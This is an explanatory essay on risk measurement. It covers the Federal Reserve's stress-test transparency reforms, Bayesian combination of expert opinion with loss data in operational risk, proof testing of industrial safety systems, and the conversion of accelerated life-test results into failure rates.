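For years the Fed described its models in general terms but did not publish them in full, and banks complained that they couldn't tell how it had arrived at their requirements. Banking and business groups sued in December 2024, as a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee notes. The Fed announced the same month that it would change the test, and in April 2025 it proposed averaging two years of results. That autumn, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) opened the models and the scenario framework to public comment. A staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025) says the framework would include written guides for setting more of the scenario's variables.

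In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Michelle Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defends these changes as fulfilling the Board's commitment to disclose every model that determines a bank's hypothetical losses and revenues. American Banker quotes her criticizing the existing test for its "limited transparency", its "unreasonable" swings from year to year, and its lack of a meaningful way to appeal. In the Federal Reserve's (2025) announcement, she said that the changes would promote due process and that the Board had made its commitment partly to avoid litigation. A supporting statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) argues that transparency would increase confidence in the test's fairness, and that regulation of large banks affects how much credit they can provide.

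The fairness argument is strong because the test sets a legal requirement. A bank that must hold an extra 3% of capital has a reasonable claim to know why. Disclosure could also make the models more accurate, because banks and academics who can read the equations may find mistakes that the Fed's staff have missed. But banks have more reason to report mistakes that raise their requirements than mistakes that lower them, so their comments are likely to push the models toward lower requirements.

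Barr voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he warned that they could turn the test into an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". He expected projections to become too optimistic because the Fed would choose less conservative models and banks would game the ones it published. In his 2026 dissent, he argued that the public notice-and-comment process makes the tests stagnate.

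OFHEO's experience gives this last warning some support. It had published its model in detail as a regulation, which made every change slow, and the model stayed the same while the mortgage market changed. The Fed's models for 2026 were also largely the same as the year before because, the Fed explained, they were out for public comment. That one-year pause is much less serious than OFHEO leaving its model unchanged until the companies it covered collapsed. Whether the new process causes longer delays will depend on how quickly the Fed can make material changes once lending practices shift.

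*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Board approved its final stress test rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. A Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, describes their content. The rules set the models for the 2027 test and require the Fed to invite public comment each year on the scenarios and any material model changes. Banks with large trading operations will face two global market shocks each year, and the Fed will use the one that causes each bank the larger loss. From 2028, the Fed will average the two most recent results for banks that took part in both years. It chose that date so that the average would include only results from models that had been open to public comment.

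The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half and leave total requirements roughly the same. A two-year average gives the same reduction if a bank's results in different years are unrelated, because each new result changes the average by half the difference between it and the result it replaces. But if a bank's risk drifts, so that each year's result builds on the last, averaging removes only about 29% of the typical swing. Averaging also delays the response to real changes. If a bank's projected fall has been three points each year and then jumps to five, its averaged result rises only to four in the first year.

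Barr again voted no. TNOnline quotes him as saying that the final rule would significantly weaken the test, and that he feared relying on a test that lacked credibility and could no longer assess the largest banks effectively. He had said much the same in his speech a year earlier, when, Banking Dive reports, he also called for separating the stress test from capital requirements. Banks would have less reason to game a test that didn't set their capital, and the Fed could change its scenarios more freely, but it would need some other way to set the buffer. The industry was satisfied with the outcome. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the banking groups told a federal court in Ohio on December 3 that they were dropping their lawsuit.

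### Whether banks adjust to a test they know

A bank can game a stress test by exploiting errors in the model. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, but the Fed's model projects 4% for one and 8% for the other. A bank with 50 million in each has a projected loss of 6 million, which is correct because the two errors cancel. If the bank learns about the errors and moves all 100 million into the first kind, its projected loss falls to 4 million while its true loss stays at 6 million. The model is as accurate for each kind of loan as it was before, but the total is now wrong because the bank chose its loans according to the model's errors.

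Keeping the model secret makes it harder for banks to arrange their positions to suit the test, but they can still learn from published results. Glasserman and Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. They suggested varying the scenarios more to get more information from the tests. The second market shock adds a little variety, since a bank that arranges its trading positions to do well in one shock may do badly in the other.

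Some banks also appear to manage their figures for the date of the test. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues found in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* that capital ratios rose more at tested banks than at others in the quarter the test used as its starting point, and then fell back. This doesn't show that banks exploit weaknesses in the loss models, which they couldn't read in full at the time.

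The new process could give banks earlier notice of the scenario. The Fed posted its proposed 2026 recession scenario on October 24, 2025, and the test used balance sheets from the end of December, so banks had about two months to sell the assets that would lose most. They had little reason to do so that year because the buffers were frozen. The final rules change the timetable, and banks' future opportunity to adjust their holdings will depend on whether the Fed fixes the balance-sheet date before or after it publishes the proposed scenario.

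Even clear evidence that banks adjusted would not settle whether disclosure does harm. A bank that sells office loans because the scenario contains a property crash is safer if property crashes. In their theoretical paper *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams argue that secrecy deters gaming but can also deter investments that would benefit society, because a bank that doesn't know how the regulator will treat an asset may avoid it. To separate gaming from real improvement, researchers would need to compare projected and actual losses on the assets that banks moved into after the models became public. Those data don't exist yet, and a calm economy would produce few losses to compare.

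## Combining loss records with expert scenarios in operational risk

The Fed attaches no probability to the recession in its stress test. For operational risk, however, banks asked experts to estimate how often each scenario would happen, so that they could combine their estimates with counts of past losses. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. For example, a trader may hide unauthorized positions, a hacker may steal from customers' accounts, or a payment system may break down. The definition also covers fines, penalties and legal settlements, but not bad strategy or damage to a bank's reputation.

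### Four sources of evidence

Under the earlier Basel II rules, a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed for operational risk, an option called the advanced measurement approach. The model had to use the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, scenario analysis, and factors describing the bank's business and internal controls.

A bank's own records seldom contain the losses that matter most. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, write that banks typically had only several years of data, with few or no very large losses. An event that happens once in 100 years on average has about a 5% chance of appearing in a five-year record. If it does appear, the record greatly exaggerates its frequency. In their example, a bank suffers such an event within two years of starting to collect data, so its record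 implies one every two years. Past losses also don't reflect controls the bank has just introduced.

Loss records from other banks add more large events to a bank's own data, but those banks differ in size and in how they work. Commercial databases typically include only losses above about $1 million, and they usually lack data from companies that collapsed.

Scenario analysis fills some of the gaps with judgement. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes workshops in which managers and risk specialists review past events, look for weaknesses, consider current and planned controls, and estimate the likelihood and size of future losses. The business and control factors let a bank adjust for changes that its loss history doesn't yet show.

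### From single events to a year's losses

Banks commonly modelled how often losses happen separately from how large they are. The loss in a year is then a sum with a random number of terms:

Annual loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of events in the year and each X is the size of one loss. N usually follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events with a constant average rate. The sizes follow a distribution that allows for rare, very large losses, such as the lognormal or the Pareto. A computer draws a number of events, draws a size for each and adds up the sizes. After many repetitions, the totals form the annual loss distribution. The bank reads the average and the 99.9th percentile from this distribution.

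Suppose that a bank suffers a fraud of at least 1 million once every ten years on average, and that the chance of a fraud exceeding x million is 1/x². This is a Pareto distribution with a "tail index" of 2. The average fraud costs 2 million, so the expected loss is 0.2 million a year. One fraud in 100 exceeds 10 million, which means one such fraud in about 1,000 years. The 99.9th percentile of the annual loss is therefore about 10 million, or 50 times the average. (Years with two or more frauds raise it only slightly.)

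That percentile is very sensitive to the tail index. If the index were 1.5 instead of 2, the percentile would be about 22 million. The bank would need 200 years to collect 20 frauds from which to estimate the index. Even if it had those 20 and knew the exact frequency and the type of distribution, 95% of such records would give an index between about 1.35 and 3.27, with estimates of the 99.9th percentile running from about 30 million down to 4 million. In a simulation by Shevchenko and Wüthrich, estimates of the tail index from losses alone were also volatile until many losses had accumulated.

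### Giving a judgement the weight of data

Many banks combined their sources with improvised rules, such as averaging two frequency estimates with weights that an expert chose. Shevchenko and Wüthrich proposed Bayesian inference instead. The experts' opinion becomes the prior distribution for the annual rate, and the bank updates it as events do or don't occur. If the prior is a gamma distribution and the counts are Poisson, the updated estimate is simple:

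Estimated rate = (m × experts' rate + number of events) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of years in the record and m is the weight of the experts' opinion, in equivalent years of data. The record's share of the total weight is n / (m + n), which rises as the record grows.

Suppose the experts expect one event in ten years and the bank gives their opinion the weight of ten years of data, as if it had already recorded one event in ten years. If the next five years pass without an event, the estimate falls to 1/15, or about 0.067 a year. If they contain two events, it rises to 3/15, or 0.2. The five-year record alone would have given zero in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

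The next table keeps the experts' rate at 0.1 a year and changes only the weight.

| Weight of the experts' opinion | Estimate after no events in five years | Estimate after two events in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 years | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 10 years | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| 50 years | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Two events change the estimate by a factor of three when the weight is two years, but barely change it when the weight is 50 years. In the fraud example, the 99.9th percentile after two events would be about 18 million with the two-year weight and about 11 million with the 50-year weight.

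The weight depends on how sure the experts are. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest asking them for a best estimate and a range that they think has a two-thirds chance of containing the true rate. A range from once in 55 years to once in 6 years gives a weight of 10 years, while a narrower range, from once in 17 years to once in 7, gives a weight of 50 years. Overconfident experts give too narrow a range and therefore get too much weight.

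In the paper's example, an expert expects 0.5 events a year, with a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. This opinion has as much weight in the combined estimate as about seven years of data. The simulated true rate was 0.6, but by chance no events occurred in the first four years. The estimate from the record alone was then zero, while the combined estimate was about 0.32. The two estimates were very close after about eight years.

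### When the experts are wrong

The expert in that simulation was nearly right. When the experts' rate is wrong, the estimate improves only gradually as the loss record grows. If the true rate is 0.1 events a year and the experts say 0.05 with a weight of ten years, ten typical years with one event bring the estimate to 0.075, halving the error. For an event expected once in a century, the record may never be long enough to help.

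In *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions* (2007), Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich extended the method to three sources. Data from the whole industry supply the prior, and the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions both update it. They assume in their model that experts are right on average, and remark that only the regulator might recognize a bias, because nobody else sees the whole market. Real experts may have had a reason to estimate low, because under the advanced approach a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement for their employer.

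The method also assumes that the experts form their opinions independently of the bank's losses. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) notes that if they don't, the model must include the dependence between opinions and losses. Independence is hard to arrange when workshops begin by reviewing past losses. Suppose the experts in the earlier example hear about the two events and raise their own rate from 0.1 to 0.2. If the bank still gives their opinion a weight of ten years and then adds the same two events, its combined estimate is 0.27 instead of 0.2.

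Lambrigger and colleagues suggest estimating the experts' reliability from how closely they agree with one another. That works if each expert judges separately, but experts who have just discussed a scenario together may agree closely and all be wrong. Lambrigger and colleagues also warn that an earlier method designed for rare large losses, presented in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007), can be too sensitive to expert opinion.

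### What replaced the models

The Basel Committee's 2017 reform removed internal models, and with them scenario analysis, from the minimum requirement for operational risk. In the preamble to its version of the reform, the European Union (2024) says the Committee's analysis after the financial crisis found that internal models tended to underestimate risk. The preamble gives this finding as a reason for limiting the benefit from internal models in general, not for the decision on operational risk.

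American regulators have given more specific reasons for dropping these models, summarized in a letter from a British standards group, the Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026). Large losses are too rare to estimate a model reliably, the results depend on judgement, and banks with similar risks can end up with different requirements. Banks may also choose a model partly because it lowers their capital requirements. A bank can check a trading model against market prices every day, but it has no similar check for its estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year fraud.

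The replacement starts from the size of the business, measured by a "business indicator" that a bank calculates from its interest, fees, trading results and similar items, averaged over three years. The bank then applies 12% to the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% to the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% to the rest. The total is called the business indicator component, and for an indicator of €35 billion it is €5.37 billion.

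The Basel Committee then adjusts this figure for the bank's own history with the internal loss multiplier:

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component / business indicator component)^0.8)

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The capital requirement is the business indicator component times the multiplier.

| Loss component / business indicator component | Multiplier | Capital for the example bank |
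|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
| 1 | 1 | €5.4 billion |
| 2 | 1.24 | €6.7 billion |

A bank with no recorded losses still needs more than half of the standard amount, since a clean record does not prove that it has no risk. The logarithm in the formula dampens the effect of high losses.

The example bank has a ratio of 1 if its losses average €358 million a year. One extra legal settlement of €3.58 billion would double its ten-year average and, if nothing else changed, raise its requirement by about €1.3 billion. Ten years later the settlement would drop out of the average and the requirement would fall back, even if the bank were no safer. The Bayesian estimate doesn't drop suddenly in this way, because old events stay in it and have less influence as the record grows.

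Some evidence supports including past losses in the formula. According to the Risk Accounting Standards Board, the Federal Reserve economists Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found in 2023 that past operational losses helped to predict future ones, even after controlling for many of the banks' financial characteristics. This is probably because losses reflect things outsiders can't easily see, such as weak controls or a careless culture. The number of losses was generally a better predictor than their size. The multiplier uses the total amount lost, so a single large event can outweigh many small ones.

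National authorities may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which removes loss history from the calculation. Australia has left loss history out and Canada includes it, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association that collects operational loss data from banks. European rules also leave loss history out. *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* identified the multiplier as one reason the 2023 American proposal was tougher than Europe's rules.

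### The American proposal

The American agencies withdrew that proposal and published a new one in March 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the new proposal would abolish the internal-model approaches and tie operational risk capital to business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management. The requirement would depend on the business indicator component alone, with no loss multiplier, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Banks would still have to collect loss data, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. In July 2026 the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described the package as proposed rules, and the agencies had not proposed a starting date.

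Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the agencies' estimates for the nine bank holding companies that would have to follow the new rules. Their operational risk-weighted assets would fall from $1,745 billion under internal models to $927 billion. But these banks must also calculate their requirements under a standardized approach, which has no separate charge for operational risk and is usually the stricter of the two overall. Capital for operational risk would rise by about 15%, from $113 billion to $130 billion, when the comparison uses whichever requirement is binding and includes planned changes to the stress test and to the surcharge on the largest banks.

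The stress test also projects operational losses. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint Trades Comment on Regulatory Capital and Standardized Approach for Risk-Weighted Assets* (2026), banking groups complain that banks would hold capital for the same risk twice, once in the stress capital buffer and once in the new charge. They ask for a uniform rate of 12%, which would cut the charge for a bank like the one in the Basel example by 22%. The agencies expect their changes to the stress test to offset part of the overlap. American Banker quotes Phillip Basil of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, as saying that the proposal "really misses the mark". It also reports that Travis Hill, who helped to issue the proposal as head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubts that any complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately.

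The Federal Reserve's *Operational Risk Model* describes an earlier model that linked operational losses to the state of the economy. That model's projections depended heavily on assumptions about when rare, large losses had occurred, and it performed inconsistently from one recession to another. The Fed now prefers a model based on the distribution of losses, which is less sensitive to their timing.

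Expert scenarios still have a role outside the minimum requirement. The agencies accept that internal models can help banks manage risk, run their own stress tests and plan their capital. The Risk Accounting Standards Board wants supervisors to test whether standardized information about controls, such as unresolved audit findings, predicts later losses. In its letter, the board compares two payment businesses with the same income. One runs on ageing systems and has unresolved critical audit findings, while the other has recently tested its controls and fixes problems promptly. A formula that measures only business volume would give both the same capital requirement.

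## Proof tests of safety systems and the probability of failure on demand

The operator of a chemical plant or an oil platform can trigger many of its safety devices on purpose to see whether they work. A bank can't test its fraud controls as directly, because it can't stage a large fraud.

Many of these devices belong to a safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, a controller and equipment such as valves to bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. In an example from *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), the controller compares the reading from a tank's pressure sensor with a fixed limit. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the controller switches a small solenoid valve, which closes the large shutdown valve and stops the flow. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025) describes a common design in which air pressure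 holds the shutdown valve open against a spring, so the valve also closes if it loses power or air.

Losing power is a safe failure. It stops production, so somebody notices at once. A dangerous failure prevents the system from acting when it should. If the shutdown valve seizes open, nothing looks wrong, because the valve is normally open. Sensors and controllers can detect some of their own faults electronically, but Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that this is almost impossible for a valve that stays open. The fault remains hidden until somebody tests the valve, or the pressure rises and the valve doesn't close.

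A proof test is a periodic search for these hidden faults. The tester might simulate a high-pressure reading without raising the pressure in the tank, check that the valve closes in time, and repair whatever doesn't work. This differs from proof loading, in which engineers overload a structure to show its safety margin.

### From a failure rate to a failure probability

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective system doesn't act when it is needed. Like a stress-test result, it is a conditional probability, but engineers calculate it from the base rate of dangerous hidden faults in ordinary use.

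Suppose that faults in a single component arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a test every τ hours finds and repairs all of them. At time t after a test, the chance that the component has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the value is small. This chance climbs from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. A demand can come at any moment, so engineers take the average over the interval:

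Average probability of failure on demand = (1/τ) × ∫ λt dt, from 0 to τ = λτ / 2

Green and Bell (2017) explain in *Proof Testing* that the formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, midway between two tests. With 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0088. The component would fail to respond to about one demand in 114. Testing every two years would double the probability.

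In this example, about 1.75% of proof tests find a fault. This is twice the average probability of failure on demand, because each test takes place at the end of the interval, when a fault is most likely to be present.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for these systems, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants. For systems that rarely have to act, the standards define four safety integrity levels.

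| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the system reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example's value of 0.0088 falls just within level 2. The calculation covers only random hardware failures, so level 2 is the highest level the system could qualify for.

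The level doesn't depend on how often demands occur. If the pressure exceeds the limit once in ten years on average, a system with a probability of failure on demand of 0.0088 lets through a dangerous event about once in 1,140 years. At a plant where the pressure exceeds the limit once a year, the same system lets one through about once in 114 years.

### What a test misses

The simple formula assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, this means that the test conditions are identical to those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden fault and causes no new ones, and repair makes the component as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but say they are sometimes realistic enough.

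Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has observed that periodic tests sometimes miss faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical/Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. For example, testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, and some other tests would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials. Green and Bell add more ordinary omissions, such as failing to check for blockages in the narrow pipes that connect a sensor to the process or to confirm that a valve has closed fully.

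Proof test coverage is the share of the dangerous undetected failure rate that a test can reveal. The faults outside that share stay in place until a real demand exposes them or the operator overhauls or replaces the component. If C is the coverage and T is the time until overhaul or replacement, the average becomes:

Average probability of failure on demand = C × λτ / 2 + (1 − C) × λT / 2

If the yearly test in the example reveals only 80% of hidden faults and the component stays in service for 15 years, the faults the test can reveal contribute 0.0070 to the average probability of failure on demand and the others contribute 0.0263, for a total of about 0.033. The system drops to level 1 and fails on about one demand in 30. This is an average over the component's lifetime, during which the probability rises steadily from 0.0088 in the first year to about 0.058 in the fifteenth.

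Testing more often hardly helps. Monthly tests would lower the average only to 0.027, because each test would miss the same faults. With yearly tests, the operator would have to overhaul or replace the component about every 20 months to stay within level 2.

The plant's own records won't show the problem either. The tests would find about 1.6 failures per million hours instead of 2, so the component would look better than its designers expected. An engineer who accepted that rate and assumed a perfect test would calculate a probability of 0.0070, about a fifth of the true figure.

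Shutdown valves show how test conditions affect coverage. Kriescher writes that operators usually close them completely only when the plant is not running. In an emergency, a valve has to close against the full flow, and a spring that is strong enough to close it in the test may be too weak to do so. Testing while the plant is running would be more realistic, but it would interrupt production, and shutting down and restarting a plant carries some risk.

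Kriescher found published coverage estimates for this type of full-closure test ranging from 35% to 90%. In the 15-year example, the formula gives a probability of 0.021 at 90% coverage and 0.088 at 35%. The estimates differ partly because they define failure differently. Some of the low ones are for valves that must seal tightly, and the usual test doesn't check for leaks. Kriescher argues that restricting the flow is typically enough to prevent an accident, in which case a small leak shouldn't count against the test. But he also cites a warning that published guidance on coverage is probably based more on judgement than on test results.

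Many plants run for long periods without a shutdown, so operators supplement the full test with a partial one, which moves the valve by only 5% to 20% of its travel. This can reveal a stuck valve without stopping production, but it can't show that the valve would close completely, close quickly enough or hold back the fluid once closed. If a partial test every two months reveals 60% of hidden faults and a yearly full test reveals the rest, the average probability in the example falls from 0.0088 to 0.0044. The operator could instead keep it at 0.0088 and run the full test only every 27 months. Rausand and Lundteigen describe both uses, the first to improve safety and the second to reduce costs. If the partial test reveals less than 60% of hidden faults, an operator who has extended the full-test interval to 27 months has made the plant less safe.

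### Where the failure rates come from

A new valve has no operating history, so its manufacturer usually estimates the failure rate by analysis. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, take a rate for each failure from a component database, and add up the rates of those that would stop the valve from working. No standard database exists for mechanical parts, so the estimate can depend on subjective choices. Some manufacturers also use warranty returns or accelerated tests that open and close a valve repeatedly. Kriescher notes that these tests suit only safety functions that act at least once a week, whereas a shutdown valve may stay still for a year.

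An independent assessor may also certify that a device complies with IEC 61508. The assessor checks the design and the supporting evidence, but hasn't seen how the device performs in a particular plant, where sand in the oil may damage it.

Field data come from devices in service. OREDA is a collection of failure records from oil and gas installations, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes a handbook of failure rates based on field experience. The latest edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), gives confidence intervals and separates the rates for some devices by size, measuring principle and type of process. Failure rates depend heavily on the individual plant, so even good field data may not reflect conditions at the plant being assessed.

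Failure rates from different sources can differ enough to change the safety integrity level. Kriescher compared OREDA, SINTEF's handbook and two other databases, and found dangerous failure rates for a complete shutdown valve assembly of roughly 200 to 2,500 per billion hours. If all of these failures are hidden and a yearly test finds every one, the probability of failure on demand ranges from 0.0009 (level 3) to 0.011 (level 1). Kriescher compared databases with each other, not predictions with later failures, so the result doesn't establish that manufacturers are too optimistic. To learn whether a predicted rate is right for a plant, the operator has to count failures there.

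### Revising rates and test intervals

In SINTEF's *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) suggest that operators recalculate failure rates from field data about every three years. The field rate is the number of dangerous undetected failures divided by the combined service hours of all comparable devices. If those hours multiplied by the number of failures exceed 3 million, the operator may rely on the field rate alone. With three failures, for example, that takes more than a million hours.

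Most devices don't produce so much evidence, and the operator then combines the field record with the design rate. The method is the same Bayesian updating that banks used to combine loss records with expert opinion. The operator expresses its uncertainty by choosing a conservative rate as well as the design rate, and the default is twice the design rate. With that default, the formula reduces to:

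Updated rate = (1 + number of failures) / (1 / design rate + hours in service)

The design rate therefore counts as much as one observed failure. Hauge and Lundteigen give an example with 35 blowdown valves, which release gas from equipment in an emergency. The design rate is 2.9 failures per million hours, so it counts as one failure in about 345,000 hours. Over three years, the valves accumulate about 920,000 hours and one fails. This gives a field rate of 1.1 per million hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.2. Combining the design and field rates gives an updated rate of 1.6 per million hours.

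This default would give a very low design rate too much weight. A rate of 0.01 failures per million hours would carry the weight of more than 10,000 years of service, so no plant's record could change it much. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore set a minimum of 0.5 per million hours for the conservative rate, because they don't believe any field equipment can reliably achieve a lower one. With this minimum, the same design rate has the weight of only about five years of service.

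A lower failure rate may justify less frequent testing. In the valve example, the design rate is about 1.8 times the updated one, which would allow an interval of 22 months instead of 12. The procedure rounds this down to 18 months, the next shorter interval on a fixed list. It also limits the new interval to between half and twice the original, with a maximum of 36 months.

Doubling the test interval requires stronger evidence. The field failure rate must be less than half the design rate, and its whole 90% confidence interval must lie below the design rate. The operator must halve the test interval if the field rate is more than twice the design rate and its whole confidence interval lies above the design rate. In another worked example, 800 smoke detectors with a design rate of 0.8 failures per million hours would be expected to have about 11 failures in two years, but had only two. The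 field rate is 0.14 per million hours, with a confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45, so the operator may double the test interval. If the true rate were 0.45, the top of the confidence interval, the doubled test interval would give a slightly higher probability of failure on demand than the original design did.

A record without failures can also justify less frequent testing. If none of the 35 blowdown valves had failed, the upper limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 2.5 per million hours. That is just below the design rate of 2.9, so the operator could test every 24 months instead of 12. At 95% confidence, the level used in the rule of three, the limit would be 3.3, which is too high to allow this change.

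Hauge and Lundteigen warn against changing a test interval based on numbers alone. The operator should ask whether staff recorded and classified every failure correctly, whether the plant replaced any equipment during the period, and whether the tests could reveal all relevant faults. A longer interval may also let a component reach the age at which it starts to wear out, when the assumption of a constant failure rate no longer holds.

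Green and Bell are more cautious and would generally change the failure rate used in the calculations only if experience turned out worse than expected. This keeps a plant from relaxing its tests after a lucky run, but it may also lead to more testing than necessary, and tests cause wear and introduce human error. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), which updates the 2008 version, still includes methods for optimizing test intervals. The work remains laborious because engineers still collect failure data and recalculate reliability by hand, according to *Industry 4.0 for the Process Industry* (2023).

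### Failures with a shared cause

Operators can also improve reliability by duplicating components. Kriescher describes a pressure protection system with two shutdown valves in the same line, either of which can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently, each at the rate in the earlier example, and each gets a perfect test every year, the chance that both fail on demand is about 0.0001.

But two similar valves may fail for the same reason, such as sand in the pipe or a technician's repeated mistake. Engineers account for these common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both components at once. If β is 10%, the probability rises to about 0.00096, more than nine times the figure for independent valves. Shared failures account for over 90% of that probability. More frequent testing is a poor remedy for them. When several sensors fail because of the same calibration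 error, Hauge and Lundteigen recommend finding and correcting the cause.

A new edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on common-cause failures and clarify how the standard's scope covers artificial intelligence, according to IEC (2026), although IEC limits the AI-related requirements to hazard and risk analysis. Voting on the draft closed on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the second edition, from 2010, remains current.

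## Accelerated life tests and the conversion of stress results into rates

A proof test shows whether a device works today, but not how long a new product will last. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. In an accelerated life test, engineers make components fail sooner, usually by running them under harsher conditions than normal. They then convert the results into a lifetime or failure rate for ordinary use.

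To convert the result of an accelerated life test into a base rate, engineers need a model, supported by physics or long experience, of how fast one known failure mechanism runs at each level of stress. The earlier conversions required knowing how often the severe condition occurs, but in these tests that condition may never occur in use.

The simplest conversion applies when a test runs a product more often without adding stress. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it reaches the same number of loads in about ten months, an acceleration factor of 112/8, or 14. This assumes that each load causes the same wear at either pace, which isn't true for every product. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overestimate their life.

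Highly accelerated life testing, in which engineers shake, heat and cool a prototype until it breaks, has a similar name but doesn't yield a field failure rate. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Through Testing* (2015), the tests are too short and too harsh to assess reliability. Engineers usually leave out humidity because its effects take too long to appear.

Some engineers have nevertheless proposed using these tests to "demonstrate" reliability. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Thomas, describes the extreme case, in which someone concludes that a product is reliable in normal use because a few units survived a single very high stress. That conclusion depends on how the probability of failure changes with stress, which a test at one stress level can't show.

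### From test hours to a failure rate

Heat speeds up many of the chemical processes that make products fail. The usual model is the Arrhenius relationship, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius discovered from observations in the late 1800s. It gives this acceleration factor:

Acceleration factor = exp[E × 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, and 11,605 is a physical constant. E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV). For a simple chemical reaction, it is the minimum energy the reaction needs. In most accelerated tests, it approximates how strongly a more complicated process responds to temperature.

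Suppose a manufacturer tests chips at 125°C that will run at 55°C, and the activation energy is 0.7 eV. The reciprocals of the two temperatures in kelvin differ by 0.000536. Multiplying this difference by 11,605 and 0.7 gives 4.35, and the exponential of that is about 78. Each hour of testing therefore equals about 78 hours of use.

If 77 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125°C without a failure, the test represents about 6 million chip-hours at 55°C. When the failure rate is constant, the rule of three applies to hours as well as trials, so dividing 3 by 6 million gives a 95% upper bound of about 500 failures per billion hours. At that rate, a chip would have about a 0.4% chance of failing in a year of continuous use.

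The same clean test gives very different bounds at other activation energies.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Use represented by 1,000 test hours | Upper bound, failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 1,740 |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years | 930 |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 500 |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years | 270 |

The bound at 0.5 eV is about 3.5 times the bound at 0.7 eV. A test at one temperature with no failures is consistent with every row, so the activation energy has to come from other evidence.

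The constant failure rate is also an assumption. At 0.7 eV, no chip has gone through more than 8.9 simulated years, so the test cannot show whether chips would wear out in their twelfth year. Without assuming a constant rate, the manufacturer can say only with 95% confidence that no more than about 3.8% of chips should fail in the first 8.9 years.

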